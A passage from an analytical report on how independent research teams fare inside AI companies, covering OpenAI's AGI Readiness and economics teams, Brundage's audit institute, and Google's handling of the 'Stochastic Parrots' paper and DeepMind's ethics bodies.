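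Toner gave her account on a podcast in May 2024. She said that after the paper came out, Altman started lying to other directors to push her off the board, while they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The directors fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board attributed the firing to a loss of trust between him and the old directors, not to worries about product safety.

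According to both accounts, Altman objected to the paper after it was published. The accounts differ on what he told the other directors in private conversations. His legal concern was reasonable, since a regulator could well have cited a director's criticism. The same concern makes companies reluctant to fund research that might produce awkward findings, but Toner wrote this paper for a university and OpenAI did not fund it.

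The episode also affected the research team because the board was part of the audience for Brundage's advice. Toner testified in 2026 that she was used to directors not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said the board had little confidence that it knew enough to make informed decisions, Courthouse News reported. Advice to a board with so little information could have only a limited effect. Campbell told the court that after Altman's return she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Brundage was more positive, and in October 2024 called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction.

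The researchers had not sided with the directors against Altman. Brundage was one of the first to sign the staff letter calling for his reinstatement. Campbell also signed, but she testified that she did so because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage explained his decision in a public post. He lacked time, found it hard to publish, and believed that some of his work would have more effect outside the industry. He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that working with colleagues every day made it difficult to be impartial about their company, and that he was sure his analysis was somewhat biased. Even where it wasn't, his employer affected how people received what he said. And he had already given the executives and the board much of his advice. He could not say which of these reasons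 mattered most.

He still accepted some limits on publishing, though OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. He thought that policy research belongs outside companies more often than safety and security work does, but that companies still need people inside who push for good policy positions. He still recommended OpenAI as an employer. In his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduced, he told them that they had an obligation to speak up and that doing so usually has milder consequences than people assume.

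Press accounts overstated Brundage's complaint about publishing. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on his research, and Obsolete concluded that the company had policed his publications too harshly. Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of tightening its rules or name a paper that it had stopped. Obsolete also quoted a commenter who inferred that executives must have ignored his advice, since he was unlikely to have run out of things to tell them. That is possible. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, but they could agree and still do little about it.

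The post's mild tone is weak evidence either way, because Altman and other OpenAI staff commented on drafts and Brundage was still considering an offer of support from the company. OpenAI's public response was also friendly. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We fully support Miles' decision to pursue his policy research outside industry," where the company expected him to have an impact "on a wider scale." The statement did not explain why OpenAI dissolved his team.

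### What an outsider gains and loses

Leaving gives a researcher more freedom to publish, and it helps most when the research is about the company itself. Brundage was able to propose outside audits of AI developers while he was at OpenAI, in a 2020 paper with his co-authors. But an employee who designs the audit of his own employer will struggle to persuade anyone that it is strict enough.

Policy researchers who leave an AI company mainly lose access to information. Brundage expected to lose some, but he thought public evidence was enough to show that policymakers should hurry. He also saw no large gap between the capabilities inside AI companies and those available to the public. But one of his own examples suggests that outsiders can fall behind. People inside the leading companies had come to see that a model can perform better if it uses more computing power while answering, and not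 only during training. Outside analysis of what this meant for policy had only recently begun in earnest. In the meantime, an outsider might have designed a rule that counts only the computing power used in training, and such a rule could miss some of the most capable systems.

An outsider also gives up the kind of influence that produced the system cards. After leaving, Brundage could publish criticism of GPT-4o's testing but could no longer help run the tests. His argument for leaving is therefore stronger for work on audits and regulation than for work that requires unreleased models or internal records. It also depends on someone staying at the company to do that internal work.

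OpenAI offered Miles Brundage's new organisation funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, without requiring a review of its publications. In principle, these terms would have left him freer to publish than he had been as an employee. He still hesitated, because accepting could compromise his independence or make people think it had.

### Where the staff and projects went

OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and divided the rest of the staff among other groups. Campbell testified that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without the kind of research her team had done, according to The Mendocino Voice. She also said that about half of her team left OpenAI rather than take other posts there, according to an account of the trial posted by SarkariForms.

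She was also speaking about Superalignment, a technical team that had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The Mendocino Voice reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both teams, but CNBC had confirmed in May of that year that Superalignment had been disbanded, and the earlier date is almost certainly right.

Some of Brundage's projects, he did not say which, went to Mission Alignment, a team led by Josh Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2017. Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024, a month before Brundage left. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, wrote that it was meant to keep models safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* instead describes its purpose as promoting the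 company's stated mission. In an event listing, OpenAI (2026) described Achiam's job as helping to define and "evangelize" that mission, which is closer to Platformer's account. Promoting a mission differs from asking whether the company is living up to it, so the team may have been a poor fit for Brundage's projects.

Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda. Achiam became chief futurist, working with Jason Pruet, a physicist.

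Achiam's new job still looked a lot like policy research. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he said he would study how the world will change in response to AI and help people deal with problems early. But he announced this in the newsletter of OpenAI's Global Affairs department, under the heading "AI for DC". His first paper in the role, on international security, had Makanju among its co-authors, and the company's head of national security policy introduced it. The researcher and the staff who deal with governments were therefore working together, though that doesn't make the paper wrong.

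According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal had also left by mid-August 2026. Agarwal had co-written the 2023 paper on agents and later led safety teams. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented that summer's leadership changes as a shift in corporate focus. In under two years, Brundage's projects had lost their original team, the team that inherited some of them, and that second team's leader.

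### Brundage's audit institute

In 2025, Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched publicly in January 2026. It aims to make outside audits of frontier AI companies effective and universal. *The Launch of AVERI* defines these audits as rigorous third-party checks with secure access to non-public information. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with agreed standards. AVERI develops standards and tools, runs pilot projects and tries to increase demand for audits, for instance among insurers and corporate customers, but it does not plan to become a large auditing firm itself.

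Independent audits would recover some of the access that Brundage gave up by leaving, because auditors could read internal records without working for the company. But companies would have to agree to the audits, or governments would have to require them. In the podcast interview *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses in the laws passed by California and New York. OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026 went further than the testing that Brundage's team had started, but access was still limited.

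Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. At that rate of spending, $7.5 million would last about 14 months. No donor provides a majority of the funding. The funders include Coefficient Giving, several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer with a business interest in audits. OpenAI is not on the list of funders, though it has offered free use of its models, as have Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two other companies. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI to run Strategic Futures, was one of AVERI's advisers at launch.

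### The record on the seven conditions

The teams had better access to decision-makers than most researchers get, and they could directly influence OpenAI's testing. But they had little protection if the company decided it no longer wanted them.

| Condition | Record of Policy Research and AGI Readiness |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Brundage advised executives and the board. He did not make public whom he reported to. |
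| Power to stop publication | OpenAI reviewed papers under rules that Brundage helped write. He found the limits too tight but named no paper that the company had blocked. |
| Security of money | OpenAI paid for the work for about six years, then dissolved the team when its leader left. |
| Access to data | Staff could study models before release. How much they saw of users' records is unclear. |
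| Route to decisions | Strong on testing and system cards, where the researchers did much of the work. Weak on legislation, as with SB 1047. |
| Separation from lobbying | The research had its own leader, but political hires reportedly took over part of his work. Achiam later published through Global Affairs. |
| Protection of staff | OpenAI let staff look for other jobs inside the company. Until May 2024, its exit agreements threatened the equity of leavers who criticised it. |

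## OpenAI's economic research and its tie to company advocacy

OpenAI kept its economists together when it dissolved its AGI Readiness team. They had been a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, and Brundage wrote in October 2024 that they would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. They have since regularly published studies on AI and work, using records that no university has. But one of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what the team could publish.

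### Where the chief economist sits

Chatterji is a business professor at Duke University who had coordinated the Biden White House's $52 billion semiconductor programme. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment on 22 October. He would study growth, jobs and the effects of building AI infrastructure, and his work would also help the company serve developers and business customers. OpenAI hoped the research would help policymakers "maximize the benefits of AI as an economic driver" and prepare for the challenges.

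Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, had a lot of freedom at the start. In a podcast interview, iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*, he recalled asking for a job description and being told to write it himself. He set up three groups to study jobs, how businesses adopt AI, and the "AGI economy", his term for questions that economists don't yet have the tools to answer. By August 2026 he led roughly a dozen people, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed to work*, and expected them to find important problems themselves instead of following a fixed agenda.

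Chatterji's reporting line is less clear. The announcement did not name his manager. OpenAI filed the announcement under Global Affairs, the department that deals with governments, and later filed two of the team's 2026 studies there, but it filed a data release under Research. OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement, *Economist*, lists a post on the team under Finance. These labels may reflect only who runs each part of the website or whose budget pays the salary.

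According to the job advertisement, the economist would help produce "applicable takeaways across policy, product, and our organization", so OpenAI does not expect the team to keep its work separate from the company's policy positions. The job pays $266,000 to $385,000 plus equity, and staff with equity lose money if their findings seriously damage the company, whoever their manager is.

### What Wired reported

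In December 2025 Wired, relying on four unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. According to eWeek's summary, one of them, Cunningham, wrote in his farewell message that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, turned this into the stronger claim that the team was acting like a "propaganda arm".

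On the company's Slack, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns. He wrote that OpenAI should not avoid "hard subjects", but that because it was also the leading company putting AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He wanted it to "build solutions" as well as publish. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said that its economic work had grown in scope since Chatterji arrived.

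Cunningham's departure, Kwon's message, which Wired saw, and Friedlander's on-the-record denial are well documented. Wired learned of Cunningham's message from its sources. The more serious allegation, that OpenAI holds back unfavourable findings, comes from anonymous sources. One was an economist who had worked with the company and thought it increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. eWeek and Landymore both attribute the departures to perceived censorship, but neither names a study that OpenAI blocked. Having four sources makes the allegation more credible than having one, but former colleagues can easily share an impression without each having seen separate evidence for it.

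Kwon's message is consistent with both sides' accounts. He may have wanted the team to publish findings about job losses together with a plan for retraining people, which would be more useful than the findings alone. But nobody has a good solution to very large job losses, so a study that has to wait for one might never come out. Friedlander's reply doesn't show which account is right either, because a team can publish more studies every year while its managers hold back the worst results.

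### What the economists published before 2026

OpenAI's early published studies lean towards good news less than critics suggest. If the company were suppressing bad news, its published studies should show such a lean.

OpenAI's best-known economics paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, came out in 2023, before Chatterji joined. Tyna Eloundou, Mishkin and two co-authors used O*NET, a US government database that divides occupations into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time each task took. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. The result was alarming for workers, but it also made OpenAI's product look powerful.

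In September 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and several colleagues published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which used software to sort a large sample of conversations by topic. According to Landymore, OpenAI presented the study as evidence that ChatGPT created economic value. But messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total in a year, which was awkward for a company trying to sell ChatGPT to employers. Cunningham left OpenAI the month the study was published.

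OpenAI also released GDPval that September. In this benchmark, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, and the judges rated its work at least as good as the expert's on about 48% of tasks. A company that released only flattering results would be unlikely to publish that ranking.

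Wired's sources had a better example in a later report, which claimed that OpenAI's products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day, a figure the company could use unchanged in its sales material.

### The jobs study of April 2026

Four months after Wired's story, the team published its most ambitious study of job losses, *The AI jobs transition framework*. In it, Richmond (2026) argued that exposure, the kind of measure used in 2023, is too blunt to show which jobs are in danger. For example, a model may be able to do most of a court reporter's tasks, but in most of the United States the law still requires a person to certify the transcript.

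Richmond therefore added two measures to exposure. One is whether the job needs a human, because of a licence, a relationship with the customer or physical work. The other is the elasticity of demand, which is how much more of the service people would buy if it became cheaper. Richmond's estimate for home health aides is –0.8, meaning that if their care became 10% cheaper, people would buy 8% more of it. If the price fell because each visit needed 10% less labour, total work would be 1.08 × 0.9, or about 97% of what it was, so some aides would lose hours. At an elasticity of –1.5, people would buy 15% more and total work would rise by about 3.5%.

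Applied to 921 occupations, the method gives these shares of American jobs:

| Group | Share of jobs | What Richmond expects in the short term |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | AI could do the work with far less human involvement |
| Will reorganise | 24% | Employment may fall, but workers remain necessary |
| Grow with AI | 12% | Lower costs may bring in enough new customers to add jobs |
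| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in one direction yet |

OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, produced both of the new measures. Richmond checked some of the model's elasticities against published research and called them largely consistent. But for teachers, GPT-5.4 gave between –0.3 and –0.45, while a study of teachers in Wisconsin found –0.72. An error in that direction makes job losses look more likely, so it doesn't make OpenAI look better, but it suggests the percentages are rough.

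The study also compared its job groups with actual ChatGPT use and found about three times as much use in high-risk jobs as in those facing less immediate pressure. Axios, which saw the study early, described this in *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) as workers in vulnerable jobs using AI for three times as many of their tasks. The data can't show that, because Richmond did not know users' occupations and assigned conversations to jobs by their content. A café owner's request to reconcile invoices would therefore count as bookkeeping.

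The results are also less encouraging than that headline. The first two groups make up 42% of jobs, or about 62 million, and employment could fall in both. Only 12% of jobs are in the group that might grow. OpenAI's shorter summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), is gentler about the second group. Richmond warns in the key findings that these jobs "may see declining employment", but the summary describes them as likely to reorganise and mentions only that some activities might need less labour. It also advises governments to consider "policies that encourage adoption" of AI in occupations that could grow. OpenAI would profit if governments followed this advice, though the advice may still be right.

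OpenAI is careful elsewhere in the summary. Since early 2024, unemployment has risen more in some less-exposed occupations than in those at greatest risk, but OpenAI warned that damage from AI might show up first in hiring or wages. Chatterji was similarly careful on the iCapital podcast. He praised a Stanford study that found signs of harm to young workers, but did not think it had ruled out other explanations. He said he worried most about people starting their careers.

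### Later studies and the data release

The studies that followed have been easier for OpenAI to live with:

- In June 2026 OpenAI applied the same method to the European Union and found a smaller share of employment in occupations with high automation potential than in the United States.
- The first report in a series on business users, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, had ChatGPT sort a sample of work messages by task. It classed 16.8% as belonging to some other occupation than the user's, such as a marketer writing code. In a follow-up, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), the company suggested that jobs could broaden as a result.
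- The November 2026 report on freelancers, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, used data from the job platform Upwork. Its opening summary mentions larger budgets for AI-related projects, but describes what happened to freelance work in general only as "shifting demand".
- In December 2026 OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reported that requests to its most capable models had risen 3.5 times per business user in seven months, against 1.4 times for all requests. Use grew somewhat faster in departments where a new model had improved more on GDPval, but the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments, which could easily be chance.

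The December study is close to market research. It offers investors evidence that customers want the expensive models, but it has little information for policymakers about what happens to workers.

A data release in October 2026 may prove more valuable than any of these reports. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) provides public data on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. Outsiders can combine the data with other economic statistics and reach conclusions that the company might not like. But OpenAI chose the categories, and these totals can't show what happened to individual workers who used ChatGPT or whose employers did.

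### Why the list cannot settle the dispute

OpenAI's unflattering papers show only that it doesn't block everything unwelcome. Suppose one team completes six reassuring and six alarming studies, and its managers block four of the alarming ones. Another team completes six reassuring and two alarming studies, and publishes them all. Outsiders would see the same mix of papers from both teams. A list of publications also omits any study that nobody started because the answer looked likely to cause trouble.

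Better evidence must come from inside the company. OpenAI could register each study before anyone sees the results and later report what happened to it. Records of publication review would show what changes reviewers requested and how long approval took. A court could order the company to hand over drafts, which readers could compare with the published versions. Former staff could name the studies they have in mind, if their contracts allow it. Any of this evidence could also clear OpenAI, so the company has some reason to keep a register if the allegation is false.

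### Zoë Hitzig and the advertisements

Zoë Hitzig, another OpenAI researcher, publicly resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She also co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* with Cunningham and others.

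Hitzig explained in the New York Times why she quit. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to study. She did not object to advertising as such, since models are expensive to run. OpenAI had promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*, she believed the promise for the time being but expected the new revenue to give the company strong reasons to break it. She proposed binding independent oversight, or putting the data in a trust with a legal duty to its users. Users may not pressure OpenAI much, because 83% of people in a Forrester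 survey said they would keep using the free version with advertisements.

Unlike Wired's sources, Hitzig signed her name, but she did not accuse OpenAI of blocking a study. Madhyamam's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift* quotes her as saying that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. If she is right, OpenAI neglected this research before there was a draft to suppress. That would matter a great deal here, because a proper study of these advertisements would need conversations that only OpenAI holds. Her prediction about the privacy promise remains unconfirmed, and she later moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

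### Policy proposals and research grants

On 6 April 2026, ten days before Axios covered the jobs study, OpenAI published the policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to e-Discovery Team's *Will AI Take My Job?*, the paper starts from the premise that a transition to superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) has already begun. A career-advice article, *OpenAI Admits Jobs Are at Risk. Here's Your Plan*, lists robot taxes, public wealth funds and a four-day working week among the paper's proposals.

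A robot tax would make it more expensive to replace people with AI and could reduce OpenAI's sales, so the paper includes more than policies that would benefit the company. But by the standard of Helen Toner's work on costly signals, proposing the tax is weak evidence of commitment, because OpenAI loses nothing if legislators ignore the idea. Lobbying by OpenAI for a specific bill containing such a tax would be stronger evidence.

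The proposals also need research that the economists are well placed to do. When Brundage left in 2024, he asked what a robot tax would achieve, and whether a tax on computing power or no special tax would work better. A 13-page paper with several other proposals has little room to address these questions, and none of the team's studies described above compares these taxes.

The economists' work nevertheless supports the company's policy campaign. In his foreword to Richmond's study, Chatterji listed the policy paper among the ways OpenAI was informing the public. The Global Affairs newsletter then combined Richmond's groups with a survey of 5,060 people. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) reported that workers at higher risk were no more afraid of losing their jobs than most others, though they wanted more say over how their employers used AI. Research and advocacy thus share material,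 which is part of what Cunningham had complained about, but none of this shows that anyone altered a result.

OpenAI also began supporting outside economists through its Economic Research Exchange, launched in June 2026, which Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* describes as a programme to fund independent research. On its page about the programme, OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first group, by researchers at universities including Chicago, Berkeley and Yale, with support from its own economists. These researchers keep their university jobs, so they risk less than OpenAI's employees do if they publish findings the company dislikes. But OpenAI does not say on the page whether it may review or stop their papers, and even without a veto, its funding can influence which questions they propose.

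### Should readers treat all of it as lobbying?

Some critics would ignore these distinctions and read everything a company publishes on policy as lobbying. They have a good case, because OpenAI chooses the questions, owns the data and decides when to publish, and its government affairs department then distributes the results. A reader cannot tell an honest finding from a convenient one. Even Brundage, who managed this kind of research for years, thought such suspicion reasonable.

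Companies can be suspected of self-interest whatever their research concludes. Wired's sources thought that OpenAI's reassuring studies served its business. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation after its chief executive warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. Since either message can be dismissed as lobbying, readers who want to know what will happen to jobs still have to look at the evidence, much of which only these companies hold.

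A more useful test of a study is how much of it an outsider could check. Anyone with O*NET and a capable language model could repeat most of Richmond's sorting of occupations, and would soon find out if the 18% depended on a convenient assumption. The comparison with ChatGPT use relies on private records, so readers have to trust OpenAI on it. The advice to encourage adoption is not a finding, so the critics are right to treat it like any other company's request to a government.

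This approach can't correct for the choice of subject, which is where Hitzig thought OpenAI was failing. The company has made a small attempt to give its staff more freedom. In *The future of the firm*, two employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, consider, among other things, whether AI will widen differences in pay. OpenAI hosts the essay on a platform for independent voices, with a note that the views are their own. The note doesn't specify who decides which essays appear.

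### The record on the seven conditions

OpenAI's economists have had more lasting support than its AGI Readiness team did, and better data than most outside researchers. They are also much more closely tied to the company's advocacy.

| Condition | Record of OpenAI's economic research team |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | OpenAI did not name Chatterji's manager when it announced his post. Its website connects the team with Global Affairs, Finance and Research. |
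| Power to stop publication | Unnamed sources allege that OpenAI avoids unfavourable findings, which it denies. The press accounts name no blocked paper. |
| Security of money | The team outlived AGI Readiness and was still hiring in August 2026. It depends on the company's budget. |
| Access to data | Strong for staff, who can analyse ChatGPT use. Outsiders get totals by country and activity. |
| Route to decisions | The team's duties include advice on policy and products. Its effect on OpenAI's public policy advice is easier to see than any effect on products. |
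| Separation from lobbying | Weak. Global Affairs publishes and reuses the team's work, and Chatterji has promoted the company's policy paper. |
| Protection of staff | Some staff can publish essays as their own views. Cunningham set out his complaint in a farewell message, when he no longer had a job there to protect. |

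## Publication review and autonomy at Google and DeepMind

Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's publication review treats unfavorable findings, because nobody has publicly named a study that the company blocked. Google's review is better documented. In 2020 a Google executive ordered staff to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, and journalists later obtained emails from both sides, internal rules and drafts of other papers. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking some independence from Google. By 2025 DeepMind was reportedly holding back papers of its own.

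### The Ethical AI team and its paper

Margaret Mitchell set up Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. Gebru had become known for a study showing that commercial face-analysis software worked far less well on Black women than on white men. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes the team as more independent than Google's other responsible-AI groups, which had closer ties to the business.

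The team's dozen or so members mostly studied products already in use, and they changed several. They got Gmail's suggested replies changed so that they no longer treated an engineer as a man by default. They helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media companies, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose. They also developed model cards, short public descriptions of where a model works well and where it fails, which were a forerunner of OpenAI's system cards.

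In September 2020 Gebru started a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other Google colleagues. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reviews earlier research on the energy that large language models consume and the biases they pick up from their training text. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on almost half a trillion words, far too many for anyone to check. VentureBeat quotes the paper's view that relying on datasets "too large to document is therefore inherently risky".

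Gebru had told several senior people about the project, including Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, who replied that he would learn from reading it. The paper got internal approval and was submitted to a conference. In late November, an executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru about a week to withdraw it or remove the Google researchers' names.

### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Dean explained the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer published with one of Gebru's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the researchers had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers from several departments then found that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased.

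Gebru wrote that she had notified the public relations and policy staff before she began writing, had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers, and had waited two months for the policy staff's comments. Nobody would tell her who had objected. According to Simonite, Kacholia gave the objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and instructed him to read them aloud and not send them. Gebru's notes include a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

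Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google revealed who had reviewed it and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also wrote to a staff mailing list, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing the message to the list. Google calls this a resignation, while Gebru says that Google fired her. Gebru had offered to leave if her conditions weren't met, but "resignation" omits that Google chose the date and added a reason of its own.

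Dean may well be right that the paper was late. Asking for two weeks' notice is reasonable, and academics do miss relevant research. But Information Age quoted Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, as saying that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean later told staff it was a problem that the paper cited environmental data that was off by a factor of nearly a hundred. Gebru defended the citation. Whoever was right, the conference accepted the paper, and researchers normally fix such an error by revising a paragraph.

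Commercial motives are a plausible explanation, because Google was already using language models in its search engine. One employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it got to search and advertising. Others blamed rivalry among the responsible-AI teams. Gebru had also clashed with managers over how Google treated women and Black employees. Simonite could not establish who made the decision or why.

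Google failed to keep the paper from the public, partly because two of the paper's writers worked elsewhere. A version appeared online without Google's name and listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. She had been searching her email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

### The "sensitive topics" review

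Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) that Google had added another layer of review, which employees said began that June. Google's standard review covered every paper that staff submitted outside the company and checked for problems such as disclosure of trade secrets. Under the new review, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any of dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

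A reviewer who checks for trade secrets has a fairly definite question to answer, and the finding can often still be published once the secret is removed. By contrast, Google's internal page on the new review mentioned "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", and almost any unwelcome finding about a product could affect the company's reputation. Because researchers had to consult these departments first, the review could also discourage a study before it produced any results.

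Reuters found three papers in which reviewers had asked for a less negative account of Google's technology:

- A manager told the writers of a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding real challenges. They removed all references to Google products. A draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, but the published paper said that they could promote accurate information.
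- A paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a reference to errors by Google Translate.
- The third showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, its writers removed a discussion of the legal risks.

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the third paper, described the edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues. According to *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021), he said lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They also made the team delete references to Google's technology and the finding about copyrighted text. Google replied that it did not object to the subject and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms used inaccurately.

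That could explain some of the edits. "Breach", which the lawyers also removed, has a legal meaning that the researchers may not have intended. But "concerns" is not a legal term, and deleting a finding is more than a correction. The company had a reason to want that finding removed, since copyright holders could have used it in court.

Google published all three papers, and Dean said its researchers had published over 200 on responsible AI in a year. Reuters could find only leaked cases, so there may have been more. It also could not determine whether "Stochastic Parrots" had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

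### What Google changed

Google finished an inquiry into Gebru's departure in February 2021 but did not release the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that the company would simplify its publication process, set new procedures for sensitive departures and tie vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals. Dean apologised for how the company handled the matter. He told staff that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify it. Google also began testing a questionnaire to rate each project's risk, and expected most papers to need no extra vetting.

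The day before it told staff about these steps, the company announced that it would combine ten responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Grant and Bass (2021) reported that she would answer to Dean, who had defended the order to withdraw the paper.

These changes may have made the process easier to follow, but they did not reduce Google's power over publication. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. A questionnaire can spare harmless papers an unnecessary review, but a study of Google's own search engine would still go to the people with the most reason to dislike it. None of the announced changes gave researchers the right to know who had reviewed their work, which Gebru had asked for.

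The dispute hurt Google. Bengio left for Apple, a leading conference on AI fairness dropped Google as a sponsor, and one academic turned down a $60,000 grant. Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen the case that Google could police itself.

### DeepMind's ethics bodies and the autonomy talks

DeepMind's founders foresaw a conflict with their new owner, so when they sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google has never published the board's members, powers or decisions. The board may have had strong formal powers, but there is no public sign that it ever stopped a project.

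In October 2017 DeepMind launched Ethics & Society, a research unit with outside advisers. The unit could commission and publish studies, and it promised not to influence the results of those it paid for. This promise was better than anything Google offered its own Ethical AI team. The unit could give advice but had no authority over DeepMind's products or research, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone followed its advice.

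DeepMind's founders also sought a legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling their most powerful AI. Their effort to leave Google lasted three years and had a $1 billion pledge behind it, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which drew on Sebastian Mallaby's research. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's staff instead faced oversight by a council made up mostly of Google executives.

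In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, where Gebru had worked, to form Google DeepMind. Its AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures and works with another internal council that reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Google DeepMind also has a frontier safety and governance team, which Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, came to lead. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body must approve safety arguments before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. This gives the body formal power over such releases, but Google appoints its members and can rewrite the framework.

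Google has already changed its rules once on a subject that mattered to DeepMind's founders. In 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, and in February 2025 it deleted the promise. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the deal after months of unsuccessful internal objections. Some London staff began a union campaign in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

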